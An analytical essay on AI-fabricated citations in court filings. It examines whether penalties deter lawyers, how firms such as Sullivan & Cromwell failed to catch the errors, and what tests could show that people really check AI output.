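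Discipline adds less to the total because it is uncertain and slow. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries, about one in five, were flagged for a professional sanction, but the flag probably covers measures much milder than suspension. Suspension still matters a lot to a sole practitioner, who has no colleagues to keep the business going.

Overconfidence, by contrast, weakens the deterrent. If the true chance of a penalty is 10% but the lawyer believes it is 1%, a $34,000 loss becomes an expected loss of only $340 in the lawyer's estimate, so the lawyer skips the check. The loss would have to exceed $120,000 to change that decision. Steven Schwartz presumably put the chance close to zero, so no realistic penalty would have persuaded him to check.

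Checking only a few citations can make a lawyer more overconfident. Clio describes a brief with 19 citations, 18 of them real. If the fake is equally likely to be in any position, a lawyer who checks the first five has a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may then trust the rest.

### Three views of what penalties do

#### They are too small

Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. Liu and colleagues quote judges who raised penalties because earlier, smaller ones had not deterred anyone. In April 2026, Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* reported little sign that well-known fines had worked, and quoted Charlotin about a day when ten cases came from ten courts.

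The arithmetic supports the claim that ordinary fines are too low, but it gives less support to ruinous fines as the remedy. A ruinous fine that almost nobody receives has little effect on the expected cost, and some lawyers can't pay it. Raising the chance of detection would have more effect. If a court looked up every citation and fined every lawyer who filed a fake one, a fine of about $3,100 would justify the four-hour check even at the 39% rate.

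Severe penalties also need a better reason than deterrence if the lawyer's mistake caused little harm. EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, makes this argument in *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025). It discusses a prison case whose details match *Johnson v. Dunn*, where the judge removed three lawyers from the case. The motions stated the law correctly, the other side suffered no real prejudice, and the firm already had written AI policies and an AI committee. EDRM thought that paying for the extra work would have been enough. But the firm's policies had not prevented the error, which can also support the judge's decision.

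#### They cannot cure ignorance or time pressure

A penalty deters only people who know they are taking a risk. Scott Schlegel, a judge on an American Bar Association task force on AI, thinks too many lawyers still do not understand the technology's limits, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that the publicity around *Mata* would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that assumption naive.

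Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers might heed the warnings about AI tools if every court required them to declare that they understood the tools' faults and every state bar required training on them. She expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and file fabricated material anyway.

Four hours of checking may cost a lawyer $1,200 in an ordinary week and far more on the night before a deadline, when it could mean filing late. Liu and colleagues cite several lawyers who gave lack of time as their reason for not checking. Schlegel has little patience with that excuse and, speaking to AFP, told lawyers to "just do your job and read the cases". A lawyer can also reduce the cost by citing less. Checking ten citations at the same speed takes an hour, worth $300 in an ordinary week, so a $5,000 penalty justifies it if the chance of being penalized is at least 6%.

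This view best fits people without lawyers, who account for most of the cases in the database. They often do not know that a chatbot can invent a case, and they have no professional reputation to protect. It fits lawyers in late 2026 less well, because they have had more than three years of warnings. Ignorance probably explains a shrinking share of their cases.

#### They work on lawyers who never appear in the data

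Charlotin's database does not record lawyers who read about *Mata* and check every citation. It counts only people whom penalties did not deter, so the count could keep growing even if penalties had made most lawyers careful. By October 2026, the database had only 587 entries involving US lawyers, of whom there are more than a million.

This is plausible, and the calculation about reputation suggests why it might happen. But lawyers can stay out of the database for other reasons. Some never go to court, some use a better tool, some always check their citations, and some file fake citations that nobody catches. If we treat every absent lawyer as a success for penalties, almost any count would be consistent with penalties working.

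### No study compares harsh courts with mild ones

The best test would be to compare error rates in courts that punish differently, or in the same court before and after it became stricter. There appears to be no such study.

The closest evidence is Adam Feldman's *After the Hallucination* (2026), which reviews 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. (Feldman is not the lawyer sanctioned in *Flycatcher*.) The review found that lawyers who promptly admitted the error faced serious consequences much less often, while those who misled the court or repeated the error faced them more often. This helps explain how judges choose penalties, but it doesn't show whether other lawyers in those courts became more careful afterwards.

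Courts differ in how severely they respond to these errors, so comparing them could help show whether penalties reduce the errors. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* contrasts harsher courts in Texas with an appeals court whose majority only reminded a creditor's lawyer to take care. Judge Hamilton dissented because he wanted sanctions.

Penalties have also varied over time. Langham's figures show courts penalising a smaller share of American cases in 2026 than in 2025, although she describes judges as losing patience. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 in the first seven months of 2026 (9%). Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% of cases to 3%. The share of cases involving people without lawyers hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the drop. Some of the 2026 cases may still end in a penalty. If the shares stay lower, the errors began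 to decline while courts were penalising a smaller share of them, which would fit Charlotin's explanation that tools improved more easily than it would fit deterrence.

A proper study would have to sample filings rather than count published decisions, because courts that impose harsher penalties may also look harder for fake citations and publish more decisions about them. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case and stricter penalties halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Software could do much of the initial checking, since GPT-5 caught every non-existent citation in the test by Liu and colleagues. The researchers would also need data from similar courts that had not changed their penalties, to separate the effect of the penalties from that of better AI tools.

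## Telling a real human check from a paper one

Fear of penalties can lead a law firm to check its filings more carefully, or merely to adopt a policy that requires checking. Courts and insurers can ask to see the policy, but they rarely see a lawyer open a cited case to check it. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street firm, had compulsory training, a strict manual and a separate citation review, and it still filed a motion containing invented authorities.

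### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

Sullivan & Cromwell represented the provisional liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a British Virgin Islands company. The liquidators were trying to trace billions of dollars in cryptocurrency for the victims of a Cambodian scam business, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter*. On 9 April the firm filed an emergency motion asking a New York bankruptcy court for temporary relief. Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented companies on the other side, found the errors.

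Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, learned of the errors on Thursday 16 April. He telephoned Boies Schiller the next day to thank its lawyers and apologise. On Saturday he wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn, attaching about 40 corrections to the motion and to several related documents. Some quotations did not appear in the cited cases, and some citations had the wrong volume or page. AI had caused some of the errors, and people had made others.

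Dietderich's letter described the firm's safeguards in detail. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* quotes the passage on training, and Wilbur's (2026) *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* summarises the office manual.

| Safeguard | On paper | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Lawyers had to complete two modules before using AI tools, and the firm tracked completion. The course told them to "trust nothing and verify everything" | The firm knew who had finished the course, but not who checked their work afterwards |
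| Office manual | Lawyers had to check every AI-generated answer and citation before it left the firm | The people preparing the motion did not follow it |
| Citation review | The firm had a general process for reviewing citations, whether or not anyone had used AI | Reviewers missed the AI errors and some human ones |
| Responsible partner | Dietderich accepted responsibility under the court's equivalent of Rule 11 | He missed the errors too |

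The failed citation review is the most worrying. Training and manuals only work if the drafter follows them, and a separate review exists to catch a drafter who doesn't. But a "citation review" can mean opening every source or only checking that each citation has the right form, which fabricated citations usually have. A reviewer who assumes the drafter has already verified everything has little reason to do more than check the form.

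Adding reviewers helps only if they work independently. If two people each catch 80% of errors and neither relies on the other, together they catch 96%. If the second only skims what the first approved, the pair may catch little more than 80%.

Earlier in the year, Boies Schiller lawyers working on a proposed class action against Amazon apologised for failing to catch false material that their co-counsel at another firm had generated with AI. Yet lawyers at the same firm later caught an opponent's errors. Two incidents prove little, but people probably check harder when they hope to find a mistake.

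Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed all its filings in the case again and considered whether to strengthen its training. More training would be an odd remedy, because everyone with access to the firm's AI tools had already been trained. The drafter may also have used an outside tool, which the firm's access controls would not have covered. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that Dietderich's letter did not name the tool.

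Other leading firms have had similar failures. Richards Layton & Finger apologised to Delaware's Court of Chancery for AI errors in a filing and asked it not to impose sanctions (Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*).

### Experiments with law students

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted errors practising lawyers catch when they review an AI-written brief. The closest evidence comes from law students.

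Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomised trial with 127 students from two American law schools. Each student did six assignments, two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal research product that searches real sources. The researchers first trained the students to use AI, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments and saved time on five. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations and work done with Vincent AI contained three, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

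If every student finished every assignment, there were 254 for each tool, and at most 4.3% of the o1-preview assignments and 1.2% of the Vincent AI assignments contained a hallucination. Those rates are encouraging, but they depend on both the tool's mistakes and the student's checking. A student could submit clean work by checking a bad draft carefully or by receiving a good draft and checking nothing. To measure the checking alone, researchers would also have to count the hallucinations in the tools' original answers. Both tools date from 2024, and the students had no client or judge to answer to.

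A later trial tested what happens when people use AI to revise their own work. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that about 100 students first summarised a legal rule from several sources. Those who used AI for the summary did 50% to 70% better. The tasks were sequenced partly to test how early AI use affected later reasoning. At the end, every student had 20 minutes to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise a memo they had written without AI. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

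In the trial, the students with strong memos accepted AI changes that made their memos worse. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to polish a finished brief the night before a deadline is in much the same position. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that the researchers advised lawyers not to use AI when tired or under artificially tight time limits. The advice is sensible, but the trial didn't test it directly, since everyone had the same 20 minutes and nobody revised without AI.

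Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, taught a class of 72 students to verify AI output, gave them practical exercises and feedback, and encouraged them to use AI in an assignment on autonomous vehicles. Twenty-eight of the students let him study their work. He reports in LSJ's *The Siren's Song of GenAI* that few had cited invented sources, but several had cited real sources for claims that were not in them. One wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas, but the source's figure applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

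Alimardani calls the cause "verification drift," in which people start out cautious, then relax as they read fluent text that is mostly right. *Borderline disaster*, the journal article on the study, concludes that instruction and guided practice may not be enough. But he had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have prevented many errors. He also inferred the drift from the finished assignments rather than observing it.

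His own experience as a marker is at least as useful to a supervising partner. He overlooked several errors at first and found them only by comparing every claim with its source, which took several hours per assignment. A partner who reads a draft to see whether it makes sense would probably have missed them too.

In *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers struggle to evaluate AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues, and that junior lawyers struggle more. The essay reports no new experiment, but its explanation is a reason to doubt any procedure that leaves the whole check to the newest associate.

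### Whether warnings, training or accountability help

None of these legal studies compared people who faced a penalty with people who did not, or trained people with untrained ones. Research outside law fills part of the gap.

Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University study in which students used ChatGPT to summarise academic sources and do complex mathematics. Researchers warned students that it often summarises inaccurately and struggles with such mathematics. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some participants said they trusted AI with mathematics, and some blamed the time limit. A warning can therefore change how people treat one kind of output but not another. Publicity about invented cases may have taught lawyers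 to check that a case exists, but not to check the quotations attributed to it.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton business school, tested something closer to accountability by giving people feedback after each task and cash for correct answers. Both made people less likely to accept faulty AI answers, but many still did. Lawyers get much weaker feedback, because a lawyer who files an unchecked citation usually hears nothing unless it is false and somebody notices.

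High stakes may not be enough to make people trust their own judgment either. In a simulation inspired by drone warfare, participants classified images as civilians or enemy fighters and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. The participants' first answers were mostly right, but they changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed. Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, believes they took the task seriously.

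The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. This is another reason to prefer tools that open the cited passage directly.

A survey of Indian law students suggests that personal experience may teach people more than knowing about penalties does. Of the 380 students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 81.6% knew that citing an invented case could lead to contempt proceedings, but 71.1% had received no formal training. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had never seen one. However, the causation could run the other way, because people who check more will find more fakes. The ratings are also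 self-reported, and the sample was not random.

There is therefore some evidence that specific warnings and quick feedback help, but nobody has shown how much general AI training improves lawyers' checking. Nor has anyone tested whether the threat of a sanction makes lawyers better at spotting errors, rather than just more willing to look for them.

### How sanctioned lawyers explain their errors

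For 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, the journalists Jason Koebler and Jules Roscoe searched court records in 2025 for cases in which lawyers had formally explained or apologised for AI errors. They started from Charlotin's database, according to Pixel Envy's *Lawyers Caught Using A.I. Explain Why They Did It*. The lawyers blamed IT problems, family emergencies, illness, assistants and their own poor judgement, among other things. Together with other cases, their explanations point to several causes that need different remedies.

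One lawyer told the court he had not known that generative AI often fabricates legal sources, so he had not checked his quotations against anything more reliable. Basic training would help lawyers like him, but lawyers can also use AI without realising it. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that Ravinder Dhillon, a senior English prosecutor, had cited a non-existent case in the High Court, and that it understood the case had come from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). A policy on approved AI tools does little for someone who thinks they are using a search engine. Searching the web for the case name may not help either, because Google's AI summaries can describe a non-existent case from its citation alone, according to Midwest Frontier AI.

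Others knew the risk but were short of time. Midwest Frontier AI mentions a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a 30-year career who reportedly used AI to "catch up" on a filing and later resigned. Sandeep Seth, in *Lexos*, was dealing with two dying relatives. A colleague who could take over the work or ask for an extension might have given either of them more time, which another training course would not have done.

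Trust in a legal brand probably contributed to Steven Howe's errors in *Farris*, since his staff had used Westlaw's AI tool. Training that warns lawyers about "chatbots" can make this worse if they conclude that the warnings do not apply to products sold for legal research.

Some lawyers assume that someone else has checked, as Peter LoDuca did in *Mata*. Large firms make the same mistake. A California federal court sanctioned K&L Gates for not checking AI-generated material from co-counsel, even after the judge had flagged errors in it, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Is Crushing Law School Exams*. The remedy is to name one person who must open the sources and to tell everyone else who that is.

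These explanations can't show how common each cause is, because they come only from lawyers who got caught. Each was talking to a judge who could punish them, and so had reason to blame overwork or ignorance rather than indifference. Some accounts are hard to believe. One lawyer denied using AI and told a court that he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. The justices were not convinced and referred him for discipline, according to WYSU (2026).

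### Having a policy and following it

Many firms do not yet have even a box-ticking process, which records checks without changing what anyone checks. *From Process to Evidence* cites survey findings that nearly half of law firm respondents had no AI policy and that most had received no training in generative AI. Even a short written rule would be an improvement for those firms.

Such surveys show whether a policy exists, but a managing partner who answers one may not know what the firm's lawyers do. In TechNewsWorld's *Law Firms Grapple With Hallucinated Legal Logic, Shadow AI*, Andrew Adams, a partner at the law firm DarrowEverett, named hallucinations and employees' use of unapproved AI tools as the industry's two serious AI risks. A firm with a strict list of approved products could still have many lawyers using unapproved ones, and it could truthfully report that it has a policy.

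A better survey would ask lawyers anonymously how many of the citations in their last AI-assisted brief they had opened, then check the answers against a sample of the briefs. No published figure of this kind appears to exist. The evidence that people ignore policies comes from individual failures such as Sullivan & Cromwell's, which cannot show how often people follow those policies.

James Bryan Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues in *From Process to Evidence* that legal institutions use policies, training and human review as substitutes for evidence about how AI tools fail. He says policies are easy to audit and create an "illusion of diligence". He objects that the firm's verification policy in *Withers* did not specify how much checking the tool and the task required.

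The argument is strong for summaries and advice, where nobody can say how much checking is enough without knowing how the tool tends to fail. *Withers* is a weaker example, because lawyers have to look up every case they cite, however reliable the tool is, and the lawyer who broke the policy could know that without knowing the tool's error rate.

### Four tests of whether people checked

Someone who wants to know whether a firm really checks its work should ask for evidence that is hard to produce without checking. The costs below are for a brief with 40 citations at $300 an hour, using assumed times.

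| Test | Added cost | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of each source, marked at the passage the brief relies on | Three minutes a source, or $600 | Have software mark the passages, or mark ones that do not support the claim |
| Time recorded for checking | A few minutes | Invent the entry, or leave a case open on the screen |
| Planted errors, with a record of the share caught | Four hours to prepare and four to review, or $2,400 per test | Plant obvious errors, or warn the reviewers |
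| Authority to delay a filing | Extension requests, and sometimes a lost opportunity for the client | Put the power in a manual and discourage people from using it |

#### Marked sources

Courts already use a version of this test after something goes wrong, as the Sixth Circuit did with Howe in *Farris*. Marking the passage takes little extra work for a lawyer who has just read it, but much more for one who has not. The copy must come from a reliable database, because ChatGPT can invent a case's text as well as its name, as it did in *Mata*.

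An auditor would then open a few sources to see whether the marked passages support the brief. Suppose three of the 40 citations are wrong. Checking five at random would find at least one error only 34% of the time, and checking ten would do so 59% of the time. Across ten briefs with the same number of citations and errors, checking five in each would find at least one error 98% of the time. Spot checks are therefore better for judging a firm than for clearing a single brief, which makes them more useful to an insurer or a regulator.

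A report from an automated citation checker is cheaper, but it proves only that somebody ran the software. In March 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago reminded lawyers that they could submit entire briefs to Westlaw or Lexis to check citations, but three weeks later Oregon's Court of Appeals warned against trading "reflection for automation". *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) quotes both courts. An AI tool can also cite a real case in support of a legal theory it made up, and an expert quoted by TechNewsWorld warns that such a theory "passes every cite check".

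#### Recorded time

A time record can reveal a check that was too short to be real. If a lawyer recorded 12 minutes for 40 citations, they spent an average of 18 seconds on each, which is enough to find a case but not to read the relevant part. A longer entry is much weaker evidence that the check was real. An auditor could compare it with the research database's log, which might show whether anyone opened the cases that day.

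Firms should not reward people for recording more time, since that would encourage slow work and padded bills.

#### Planted errors

Planting errors is the only one of the four tests that directly measures whether reviewers catch mistakes. Liu and colleagues used the method on software, but a firm could also use it on its reviewers. It would add false quotations, wrong page numbers and misdescribed cases to an old brief, then ask the reviewers to find them. Using an old brief avoids the risk that someone files a planted error.

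The test needs enough errors to be informative. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten scores 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. With 40 caught out of 50, the range narrows to between 66% and 90%. The firm should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who flagged every citation would catch every error.

A firm could also use a copy of a current draft to estimate how many real errors remain. If it plants *S* errors and reviewers catch *s* of them, along with *r* real ones, the estimated number of real errors is:

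*r* × *S* ÷ *s*

If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors and 12 real ones, the draft probably contained about 15 real errors, about three of which remain. This estimate holds only if planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. It also doesn't cover omissions unless the firm plants those too, for example by deleting an important case that goes against the client.

*From Process to Evidence* points out that a high share of drafts approved unchanged may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. The approval rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether reviewers are really checking the drafts.

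#### Authority to delay

A reviewer who finds a problem an hour before the deadline needs the power to stop the filing, which the junior lawyer in *Lexos* lacked in practice. An auditor should ask how often reviewers delayed or cut a filing in the past year, and what happened to those reviewers afterwards. If a firm filed hundreds of AI-assisted briefs and nobody ever held one back, its drafts may be excellent, but more likely its reviewers don't feel able to stop a filing.

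When a deadline can't move, such as the last day to appeal, the reviewer needs the power to remove any citation that nobody has verified. This could work for an urgent motion like Sullivan & Cromwell's, since a judge can decide an emergency request with fewer citations but can't safely rely on invented ones.

Marked sources are probably the best test for a court, which has a particular brief in front of it and can open the cited cases. Insurers need to predict a firm's future mistakes, so they would learn more from planted errors. Small firms may find a regular test too expensive, but two sole practitioners could review each other's old briefs once a year.

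### What a Maine court ordered

Courts sometimes order a firm to improve its procedures, and they can then ask for this kind of evidence. Kelly Guagenty, a partner at a Massachusetts firm, represents a former student who is suing the Hyde School in Maine over alleged abuse and forced labour, which the school denies. In December 2025 the school's lawyers reported that they could not find two cases cited in her brief, and that she had misdescribed another and misquoted a Maine law. She first called the mistakes clerical errors, and her local counsel withdrew from the case.

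In April 2026, Guagenty admitted that the errors came from AI and said family pressures had kept her from doing her usual line-by-line check. Several people at the firm work on each brief, and she could not identify who had used AI, according to The Maine Monitor's *Attorney for Maine client faces sanctions for AI-driven errors in court filing*.

On 5 May Judge Stacey Neumann ordered Guagenty to take a course on generative AI and submit proof of attendance. Guagenty also had to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent such errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Neumann did not fine her because she had accepted responsibility and shown remorse.

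By then Guagenty had assigned two more partners to review every filing in the case, hired new local counsel, strengthened the firm's citation checks, and required staff to disclose any AI use in drafting. The disclosure rule adds paperwork, but it is useful because the firm would at least know which drafts came from a chatbot. The extra reviewers could be a real improvement or could repeat Sullivan & Cromwell's problem, depending on whether they open the sources themselves.

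A certificate of attendance would show only that Guagenty took the course. To find out whether the new procedures worked, a judge could ask the firm to submit marked sources with its next three briefs. At $600 a brief, this checking would cost $1,800, less than many of the fines for similar errors.

### Box-ticking or better checking

There is good evidence that liability encourages paperwork. Training records helped Morgan & Morgan in *Wadsworth*, and insurers ask mainly about firms' policies, so firms have reason to produce such records and policies first.

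Liability also leads to real checking, at least after a firm gets caught. Sullivan & Cromwell reread every filing in the case and found more clerical errors, which suggests that somebody looked closely. Guagenty put more senior people on her filings. The Wharton experiment suggests that people examine AI output more critically when they are paid for correct answers. But Sullivan & Cromwell and Guagenty described their own improvements to judges who could penalise them, and nobody appears to have gone back to such firms a year later to see whether the new checks were still in place.

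The box-ticking complaint therefore seems mostly right about firms that have not yet had an incident, and less right about firms that have just had one. Penalties could change ordinary practice more if judges and insurers gave little credit for having a policy and more for evidence that people use it, such as filings that reviewers held back or planted errors that they caught.

Firms have one good reason to resist testing their reviewers with planted errors. A firm that learns its reviewers miss 40% of the errors creates a record that a client could try to use against it in a malpractice claim. Courts and insurers could reduce this problem by treating honest testing as a sign of reasonable care, provided the firm acted on the results.
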